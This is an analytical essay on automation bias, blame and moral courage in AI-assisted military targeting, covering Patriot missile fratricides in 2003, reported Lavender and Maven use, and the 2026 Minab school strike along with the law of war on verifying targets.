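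People may also stop looking for information early when there is no such deadline. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe a 1992 experiment in a NASA flight simulator. An automated checklist suggested shutting down one engine because of fire damage, while the ordinary gauges showed that the other engine was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews with the automated checklist shut down the engine it named, compared with a quarter of those with a paper one. Recordings showed the crews with the automated version discussed much less information before they acted.

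Sometimes there is little contrary evidence because only the machine has detected the target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American attack in Barisha, Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most of the surveillance was trained on Baghdadi's compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. In the middle of the raid, the commander had few ways to check the target and no colleague who had been watching the vehicle and could object.

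### When colleagues agree

Patriot can run in automatic mode or in a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second look at targets before the system fired. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

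On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also classed it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. US Central Command, which ran the war, investigated. According to its summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the reports had made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

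They had good reason to take matching reports seriously, but the reports may have shared a cause. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce a false ballistic missile track. If that happened here, the presence of several batteries helped cause the error, and their agreement then made everyone more confident that the missile was real.

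Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds that a missile is on its way are 1 to 1,000, and that a report of one is ten times as likely if the missile is real. A single report raises the odds to 1 to 100, and three independent reports would raise them to 1 to 1. If one fault produced all three reports, the odds are still only about 1 to 100, but the operators will feel as though they have received three separate warnings.

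According to Central Command's summary, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, however, the officer directing the centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. The officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready would fire. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion earlier in the war, gives a similar account in *Blue On Blue* (2004), based on unnamed sources. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the exact sequence is hard to establish, but Hawley's version is more detailed and probably closer to the truth. If so, the officer never faced a decision about whether to fire, and the situation did not call for courage until after the missiles had launched.

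Riggs's sources also say that the screen of the battery that fired showed a missile launched from Iraq, tracked by several batteries and due to land on the crew's own position. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, had more time. Its screen had also begun to show the second F/A-18 in White's pair as a missile, and it had orders to launch. Its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. Because the two batteries had the same kind of equipment and saw the same kind of error on the same night, this is the best evidence from the war that extra time permits a veto. But it is a single comparison from anonymous sources, and the officers may have differed in other ways. Holding fire against orders probably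 took courage, though Riggs doesn't report what the officers thought would happen to them.

The day after the shootdown, 15 missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had hit White's aircraft. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and held fire. Sources believed the symbols were friendly aircraft. Having seen the machine make a fatal mistake, the commanders reacted much like the Australian cadets who stopped trusting labels after noticing a wrong one.

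Rank can add to the pressure from colleagues, because an order from above suggests that someone better informed has already checked. The captain of the Sides kept quiet about the Vincennes for a similar reason, though he deferred to better equipment as much as to a fellow captain. Investigators of the Patriot shootings found shared belief in the machine. They didn't document subordinates who doubted it but were afraid to contradict a superior, though such fear is a reasonable inference from the obedience experiments.

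### Training people to trust

The Patriot crews mostly did what the Army had taught them. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes the classified American inquiries, which found an organisation that emphasised "trusting the system without question". The inquiries also criticised its training for relying on "rote drills". The Army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

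Hawley traces this trust back over 20 years. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there is more traffic and objects are harder to identify. Tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training and procedures did not reflect this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 then persuaded the Army that the automatic mode worked. Hawley warned against relying on it in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

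The automatic mode also changed the operators' job to monitoring a system that ran itself, and people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens. The general in charge of air-defence training described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When something does happen, operators first have to work out what the system has been doing, which leaves them less time to judge it.

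The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, thought this style of operation suited a heavy missile attack but suited Iraq poorly, because almost everything in the air there was friendly. The board also found the main identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

Some soldiers trusted the system less blindly than others. Before the invasion, Riggs saw soldiers in Kuwait struggling to tell false tracks from real ones. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for practice. The soldiers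 in Kuwait knew that some alarms were false, but nobody had taught them which ones, and the track on 2 April reportedly looked unlike any false track they had seen.

The two crews that fired seem to have believed that missiles were coming at them, and the inquiries give little sign that they suppressed any doubts. This makes one common description of the crews misleading. French and Lindsay quote the writer Peter Singer, who says that the soldiers had a veto but were "unwilling" to use it against a quicker and supposedly better computer. "Unwilling" suggests that they had doubts but did not act on them.

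The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. *Machine Failing* is sceptical, because the identification problems would have left even experienced operators with very little time or information for an override. It puts more of the blame on a development process that tested the system with its users only when it was too late to redesign it. The Tornado case supports this, since skill could not have supplied the missing codes or radio links. But the battery that held its fire on 2 April shows that operators could sometimes catch the error if they had time to look.

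The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to an engagement, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). With this feature, the missile does not launch while an operator hesitates.

### When approval becomes routine

A Patriot crew may watch an empty screen for weeks, while officers who review targets proposed by AI can face a queue that never ends. Suppose an officer receives 100 recommendations in a ten-hour shift, one every six minutes. Spending an hour on one doubtful target leaves less than five and a half minutes for each of the others, and everyone can see the queue growing. If commanders count approved targets, the officer also ends the day with a lower total.

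Checking also seldom seems worth the trouble. If 90 of the 100 recommendations are sound, an officer who investigates them all will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An improved system therefore makes fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake is more likely to get past the reviewer.

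The best-known account of routine approval concerns Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. Reviewers often gave each name about 20 seconds, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

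If that is accurate, the review could hardly have worked. Most people the system wrongly marked as fighters would also have been men, so they would have passed. At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people wrongly listed. An officer who considers a wrongful killing nine times as bad as a missed target should hold fire when the chance of error reaches 10%. Anyone who considers it worse than that should have refused every name that came with no further evidence.

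The army could have given reviewers more time for each name, even with 37,000 names to check. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in about 206 hours, or roughly five 40-hour weeks. Thirty people, a small staff for an army at war, could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in the same five weeks. So if reviewers really had only 20 seconds, it was because commanders wanted targets quickly or did not think a longer review was worth the staff.

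The Israeli military disputed the reports. It denied using an AI system to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Citing reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin later in 2024, Kahn and colleagues also judge the account of seconds-long review "likely incorrect" and attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept.

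These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An officer could have spent 20 seconds approving a name while other people did more work before anyone bombed a house. The explanation about confidence levels does not establish how long anyone looked at a name, but it points to a different obstacle. If commanders have already accepted that one target in ten will be wrong, a reviewer who objects that this target might be wrong has told them nothing new. The reviewer needs specific evidence about that person, which takes time to find. Officers' descriptions of reviews lasting seconds are well documented, but how common such reviews were is still disputed.

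Maven, the American system, lets a small staff handle far more targets than before. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an Army corps using it needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, commanders could pick a target and choose the forces to strike it by clicking on one screen. Michael Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, after a strike, Maven could go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

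American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war, by the White House's count. That is about 342 a day, so a single desk reviewing them all around the clock would have had about four minutes for each. Ten desks splitting the work would have had about 42 minutes per target. No public figure seems to exist for how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took. The total also leaves out any targets that reviewers rejected, so nobody can use it to calculate how often they rejected one.

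Klare writes that officers "supposedly" reviewed every target before a strike. He quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out, in *Questions for Congress*, what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians. The number of American targets is well documented, but the claim that reviewers hurried through them is inferred from that number, which is consistent with either careful or perfunctory review.

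### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, introduced the term "moral buffer" in 2004, in work on the design of weapon controls. She argued that a computer interface can make people feel removed from the consequences of their actions, much as physical distance can. Operators may also come to treat the computer as a legitimate authority, and so feel less accountable for following its recommendations.

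The buffer acts on the officer's own conscience at the moment of approval, making a wrongful killing feel less bad than it otherwise would. Blame, by contrast, comes from other people and may never come at all. If the machine's involvement makes a wrongful killing feel three times as bad as a missed target, instead of nine, the officer's threshold for refusing rises from a 10% chance that the target is wrong to a 25% chance. The officer will then approve a target with a 20% chance of being wrong and feel little guilt, but would have refused the same target if a nervous lieutenant had proposed it.

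Some testimony fits this account. One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender said the machine did the work coldly, and that this made it easier. French and Lindsay quote the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who writes that such technology lends war "an air of dispassionate professionalism and a sense of moral certainty". But in the Belgian shock experiments, people who acted through a robot were no harsher than those who acted through a person. An officer who sincerely believes the machine is right may also feel untroubled for that reason alone. A moral buffer in targeting is plausible, but it has not been measured.

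### Who gets the blame

An officer can blame the machine for a mistaken approval but not for a mistaken veto, which can strongly discourage vetoes.

Count the blame for a mistaken veto as 1, and suppose that a mistaken approval brings only a share of it, s. If q is the chance that the machine is wrong, the officer who vetoes can expect blame of 1 − q, because the veto is a mistake whenever the machine is right. The officer who approves can expect blame of s × q. An officer who cares only about self-protection will therefore veto when s × q is greater than 1 − q, which simplifies to:

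q > 1/(1 + s)

If a mistaken approval brings a quarter as much blame as a mistaken veto (s = 0.25), an officer who cares only about avoiding blame will veto a strike only when the chance that the target is a civilian exceeds 80%. That officer would approve a strike even with a 70% chance that the target was a civilian. If a mistaken approval brings a tenth as much blame, the threshold is 91%, and if it brings none, the officer never has a selfish reason to veto.

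The table compares expected harm, when a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a missed target, with expected blame when s is 0.25.

| Chance that the machine is wrong | Harm from approving | Harm from vetoing | Blame for approving | Blame for vetoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 8.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The officer should approve the strike at 5% and veto it at 90%, and both choices are also in the officer's own interest. At 30%, a veto carries about a quarter of the expected harm of approval but about nine times the expected blame. Between the moral threshold of 10% and the selfish threshold of 80%, a veto always carries less expected harm and more expected blame than approval, to varying degrees. An officer who understands the risk and vetoes a strike in that range shows moral courage.

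Blaming officers equally for mistaken approvals and mistaken vetoes (s = 1) would not close the gap, because the selfish threshold would still be 50%. To lower it to 10%, the armed forces would have to punish a mistaken approval nine times as severely as a mistaken veto. If officers also judged the odds badly, that penalty might lead them to veto targets they should have approved.

All these figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured s in a real army. The psychological research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests the opposite, since people generally blame harmful action more than harmful inaction. This pattern could reverse in the military, because the people who die after a mistaken veto are often the officer's own comrades, and an officer who approves a strike can usually show that it followed procedure.

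The aftermath of the Patriot shootings fits the idea that following procedure protects people. Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case because the crew had followed the existing rules, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this an unfair judgement made with hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so the officer may not have been reprimanded. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want anyone punished either.

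Leniency towards these crews was probably fair, since the Army had trained them to do what they did. But it can't be compared with the treatment of crews that held their fire against a real missile, because Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending.

After the USS Stark failed to defend itself in the Persian Gulf in 1987, the Navy removed its captain from command and reprimanded him, and he left the service. The captain of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner there the next year, kept his command and later received a medal. The comparison is imperfect, because the Stark's captain was punished because his ship was not ready to fight, and he had not overridden any recommendation. Still, other captains could easily have concluded that wrongly holding fire would hurt their careers more than wrongly firing.

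Blame also depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake. If an officer vetoes a strike and the spared man later fires a rocket, people may trace the attack back to the veto. If the officer approves a strike on the wrong man, the records may permanently list him as a dead fighter. Suppose a mistaken approval would bring half the blame of a mistaken veto if discovered, but is half as likely to be discovered. The effective value of s is then a quarter, even though nobody intended that much leniency.

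An officer can be penalized for a correct veto too. The officer has held up a strike and annoyed the people waiting for it, and may never be able to prove that the target was innocent. Suppose the officer takes a quarter of full blame for this, whether the veto was right or wrong. With s at 0.25, an officer who is certain that the machine is wrong can then expect the same penalty for vetoing the strike as for approving it, and an officer who is any less certain is safer approving it.

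## What happened to the doubts about the target in Minab in 2026?

Short deadlines and fear of blame can keep officers from acting on a doubt, but officers also can't act on a doubt they never hear about. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. According to press reports, the strike went ahead even though an American analyst had noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, and commanders had received a software warning that their intelligence on Iranian targets was old.

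### The deaths and the unpublished inquiry

Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor gave the lowest figure, which included 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 25 US senators cited reports of at least 175. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

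The highest figure may count the adults twice. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives 168 as the minimum for all deaths, so someone may have mistaken a total for the number of children and then added the adults. The UN count is probably the most reliable, because it comes from neither government and its number of children is close to the prosecutor's.

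President Trump said on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks, the American cruise missiles seen in video of the attack. No US official has offered evidence for this, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* points out. Two days later The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

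Central Command received the inquiry's findings in April. By 23 October the Pentagon had neither published them nor set a date for doing so, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. Most of what we know about how the strike happened therefore comes from unnamed officials.

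The UN mission reported in September that two cruise missiles had hit the school, and that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as calling the crime an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes it as calling the crime an attack on a civilian object. The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. The planners could still have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school, because they believed it was part of the base. If so, the only way to prevent the strike was for someone to question the record before launch.

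### A note in an unconnected system

The building had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International (2026) compared satellite images and found that in October 2013 a single guarded wall enclosed the whole compound. By October 2016, new walls separated two buildings from the rest, the site had three new gated entrances, and two guard posts were gone. Amnesty International could not determine when the building became a school, but the school had a website and had been visible online for years.

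In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database, which still listed the building as a military facility.

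The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

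The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, but its age alone does not explain the mistake. The imagery would date to about 2019, when the walls had been standing for about three years and the analyst noticed the change. A reviewer could have seen the new walls and gates by comparing that imagery with a picture from 2013, but might have seen nothing odd when looking only at the later picture, with a label identifying the building as a naval facility.

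The analyst did the hardest part of the job by noticing that the record was wrong. But while an officer who doubted a missile warning could telephone another command centre, the analyst's note was in an unconnected tool, where only people who happened to open that tool would see it. Nobody was about to attack the building in 2019, and nothing suggests that the analyst knew the note would go no further, so it is hard to fault the analyst for not fighting harder. Pressing for a correction would have taken persistence and a working procedure, but perhaps not courage.

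### The warnings that commanders bypassed

The second warning came much closer to the strike. In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software that told users to re-verify old intelligence. According to the CNN text carried by Egypt Independent, two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The sources said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that analysts had been unable to update all the information in time.

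If the sources are right, this override went in the opposite direction from Petrov's, because people rejected a software recommendation for caution and used force. Commanders who deferred to the computer would have checked the school again, so distrust of machines would not have helped here or on the Vincennes.

The wording of the alerts affects how much they should have worried the commanders. CNN's sources describe warnings that intelligence was severely out of date, which are much vaguer than a warning that a particular building was a school. If the same alert appeared beside hundreds of targets, users may have come to see it as a formality.

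But vague warnings can still justify checking. Suppose that 1,000 targets carry such an alert and that five of them have become civilian buildings. Each target then has only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and a commander who examined one at random would almost certainly find nothing amiss. Suppose also that destroying a civilian building full of people is 100 times as bad as missing a military one, and that delaying a sound strike does a tenth of the harm of missing the target. Striking all 1,000 without checking does 500 units of harm, from five wrongful strikes. Delaying all of them for a check that catches every mistake does about 100. (All these numbers are invented.)

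The commanders could reply that surprise matters most on the first day, because the enemy will move people and equipment once the bombing starts. This is a real risk, and it could make a delay more harmful than the example assumes. But it is a weaker excuse for skipping checks before the war. The senators noted in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. At half an hour per target, 50 analysts could have re-examined 1,000 targets in ten hours.

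American doctrine also includes "target vetting", an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command did review targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone began vetting the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He called targeting a neglected career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

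### Did AI contribute?

In the first weeks, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign disagreed. They thought the compound had probably come from a list that Central Command had built over decades. They said AI mostly helped to find moving or unknown targets, whereas this target was fixed and already on file. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer analysis of the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

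Bloomberg's later account, based on people involved in the internal review, gives AI a larger role. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven software then recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to list proposed targets from hours to minutes.

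The two accounts agree more than their headlines suggest. People failed to update the record, and according to Bloomberg, Maven repeated their mistake in a recommendation. Like the Patriot crew's identification query in 2003, such a recommendation can look like independent confirmation when it only repeats an earlier step. If Maven recommended 90% of the buildings labelled as naval facilities, whether or not their labels were still correct, a school with an outdated label and a real naval facility would be equally likely to be recommended. The recommendation would therefore be no evidence that the label was correct.

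Albergotti may also be right that AI could have caught the error. Software that compares images or searches the web can find a school, but only if someone uses it to check the target. By his account, people normally review targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any that look odd for computer vision analysis. Nobody has established whether the reviewers requested that analysis for the Minab target, and they would have had no reason to if they had no doubts about it.

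Reports also differ on what Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did inside Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes a narrower role, scanning and summarising documents. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is very likely, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise, but it does not establish how much the recommendation influenced that person.

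Without the inquiry's findings, we can't say whether the school would have been hit if people had drawn up the list by hand. The wrong label would still have been there, but someone who spends an hour assembling a few targets has more chance to notice a new gate than someone who receives a finished list in minutes. The best-supported view is that the error began with people and old databases, and that Maven probably made it easier to miss.

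### The people whose job was to doubt

Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. These specialists help commanders confirm that targets are military and help compile lists of places not to strike, including schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their teams by 90%, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

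The cuts may matter more to the question of courage than to that of AI. An intelligence officer who holds up a target on the eve of a war has to explain the delay to impatient superiors. A specialist whose job is to look for schools can raise the same objection as part of routine work. Removing such specialists reduces the number of checks and leaves the remaining doubts to officers who are more likely to suffer for voicing them.

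A larger team might not have found the school. The official database listed it as military, and several earlier reviews had missed the school or failed to correct the entry. But these specialists would have been looking for signs of civilian life, and the school was not hard to find because it had its own website.

### Could anyone have refused?

To veto the strike, someone had to have doubts about the building, the authority to act on them, and enough time to do so. The table summarizes the reporting on each group.

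| | Doubt | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Thought the site had become a school | Recorded a note; no reported power over the target list | Years, but no strike was imminent |
| Reviewers just before the strike | None reported | Could normally refer a target for further checks | Usually 24 to 48 hours, for a long list |
| Senior commanders | Had alerts that intelligence was old | Could delay or drop a target | Weeks of planning, then a rush |
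| Civilian-harm specialists | Did not assess the site | Advised commanders | No part in the review |

The senior commanders came closest to having all three. They had the authority, and probably had time to order at least some checks, but as far as anyone has reported, they had no specific doubt about this building. They still had good reason to look for one, and the laws of war required them to do everything feasible to verify their targets, as Human Rights Watch (2026) points out.

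"Expediency" could describe carelessness as well as fear, so we can't conclude from the word that the commanders were cowards. To tell which it was, we would need to know what they believed and what they expected to happen if they asked for more time. The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so the unpublished findings may contain some of the answer.

Courage may still have mattered in Minab. Someone may have wanted to delay the list and kept quiet, or objected and lost the argument. But no such person has appeared in the reporting, and a braver officer with only the old label to go on would probably have approved the same target.

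### What Central Command has changed

Central Command has since tightened how it reviews and updates planned targets before it authorises a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the Maven software, have also made dozens of changes to it. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also make greater use of publicly available information about civilian activity.

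These changes address the right problem, because a flag reading "this naval facility appears to be a school" would give a reviewer a specific doubt, which is far more useful than a reminder that a file is old. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so someone has to make sure corrections reach them. Commanders also reportedly bypassed the existing alerts in February, so better alerts will help only if commanders have to deal with them before approving a strike.

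CNN's sources said in July that Central Command had "locked down" the information from the investigators' interviews and let only a handful of officers see it, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. The Pentagon had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the findings needed more work because the failures went back years.

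Cooper told the Senate in May that Minab was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, according to a New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald. Investigations by human rights groups and journalists contradict that count. If Central Command does not recognise its other mistakes, it will have trouble telling whether the new checks work.

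## What do law, procedure and training offer the person who would refuse?

No one has reported that anyone who could have stopped the strike on the Minab school doubted the target. If an officer had, the laws of war would have supported that officer, because they require attackers to check what they are about to hit. They give much less help to an officer who is unsure or whose commander has already approved the strike, and none to one whose career stalls after refusing. Procedures and training might fill some of these gaps, but most of the evidence for them comes from outside the armed forces.

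### The duty to check and the duty to refuse

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. An attack must be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the duty to verify as binding custom. Under Article 52, an attacker who is unsure whether a normally civilian building, such as a school, is serving a military purpose must presume that it isn't.

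What counts as feasible depends on the time, information and equipment available. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that when software helps choose targets, commanders must also check how reliable the software is. On that reading, an officer who has only a building's label to go on could object that nobody had tested the system on buildings of that kind, even without evidence that the label was wrong.

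Lawyers judge what is feasible by asking what a reasonable commander would do. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, see a risk that fast, AI-assisted operations could change what seems reasonable. If thousands of quick approvals become normal, an officer who asks for ten minutes will seem unreasonable, even though the treaty has not changed.

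Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, meaning those that any reasonable person would recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Soldiers have to obey other orders, and a court-martial can punish them for refusing.

Nobody commits an offence merely by disagreeing with a machine's recommendation, because software has no rank and its recommendation is not an order. Responsibility also stays with people, a point that a UN expert group wrote into its December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025)). The recommendation can serve at most as evidence that an officer made an honest mistake. But if a commander orders staff to strike everything the system rates above a certain confidence level, an officer who rejects a target above that level is disobeying the commander.

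### Three officers with the same doubt

Suppose that three officers look at the same proposed target, and each thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a clinic.

The approver has the easiest legal position. Rejecting targets is part of the job, so an approver who vetoes one disobeys nobody, and the duty to verify requires further checks if there is time. An approver who neglects those checks could in principle be punished. In the American military, dereliction of duty is a crime even when it is negligent, and Just Security considers this a more realistic charge over Minab than a war crime, which requires intent.

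A real prospect of punishment for careless approvals would offset some of the blame that officers risk by vetoing strikes, but it is hard to find someone to charge. Targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander can each reasonably blame the others because, as Just Security explains, they share the duty to verify, and a lawyer who reviews a file built on old data will see nothing wrong with it.

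The approver can also put the doubt in writing. According to Just Security, commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for Minab unless someone had specifically warned them about the building. A general alert that a file is old may not count as such a warning, but a note reading "this looks like a clinic" probably would. Whoever receives the note can no longer claim not to have known. This gives a junior officer some power over people of much higher rank, who therefore have a reason to discourage such notes.

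The subordinate is worse off, because the commander has approved the strike and refusing now means disobeying an order. A 30% chance that the building is a clinic doesn't make the order manifestly unlawful. The commander may have seen better evidence, or considered the same risk and accepted it. If the subordinate refuses and a military court finds that the order was lawful, honest doubt may reduce the sentence but probably won't prevent a conviction.

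The subordinate can still report the doubt and ask for the attack to be suspended. If a red cross then becomes visible on the video feed, the duty to cancel applies. Short of that, a 10% chance of error may make holding fire the morally better choice, but the law imposes a duty to disobey only when the wrong is obvious. Between those thresholds, refusing may be both right and punishable, so this officer needs more courage than the other two.

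A coalition officer has a national veto, which lets a country keep its own forces out of a strike that its allies want. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes such an officer at 2.47 a.m. An ally's AI system has recommended a target with a confidence of 0.94. Intelligence staff from another country, none of whom the officer has met, spent 16 hours building the file. The officer asks the legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the adviser gets 30 of them.

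This is formally the strongest veto of the three, since a country gave it to the officer for exactly this purpose. But the officer can hardly use it well, because the evidence belongs to somebody else. The 0.94 is also hard to interpret. If the system is right 94% of the time when it gives that figure, an officer who considers a wrongful killing nine times as bad as a missed target should approve, and one who considers it 20 times as bad should refuse. If nobody has checked the figure against results, the officer can't use it to justify either decision.

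The officer in the story approves the strike, which goes well, and thinks about it for six months afterwards. The article's closing message to readers is "You can say no", but the officer had no agreed procedure for doing anything other than approving the strike.

### What the rules on autonomous weapons add

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate the weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. None of the main requirements listed in the department's announcement mentions automation bias. The directive covers weapon systems, so it is poorly suited to software that only lists targets for people to approve.

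That wording may not last. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid ...", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary a week later, worried that the revision might reduce testing or limit people's ability to use judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for clearer definitions instead of a complete rewrite. The 90 days ended in early September, so an officer who wants to rely on the 2023 text should check that it still applies.

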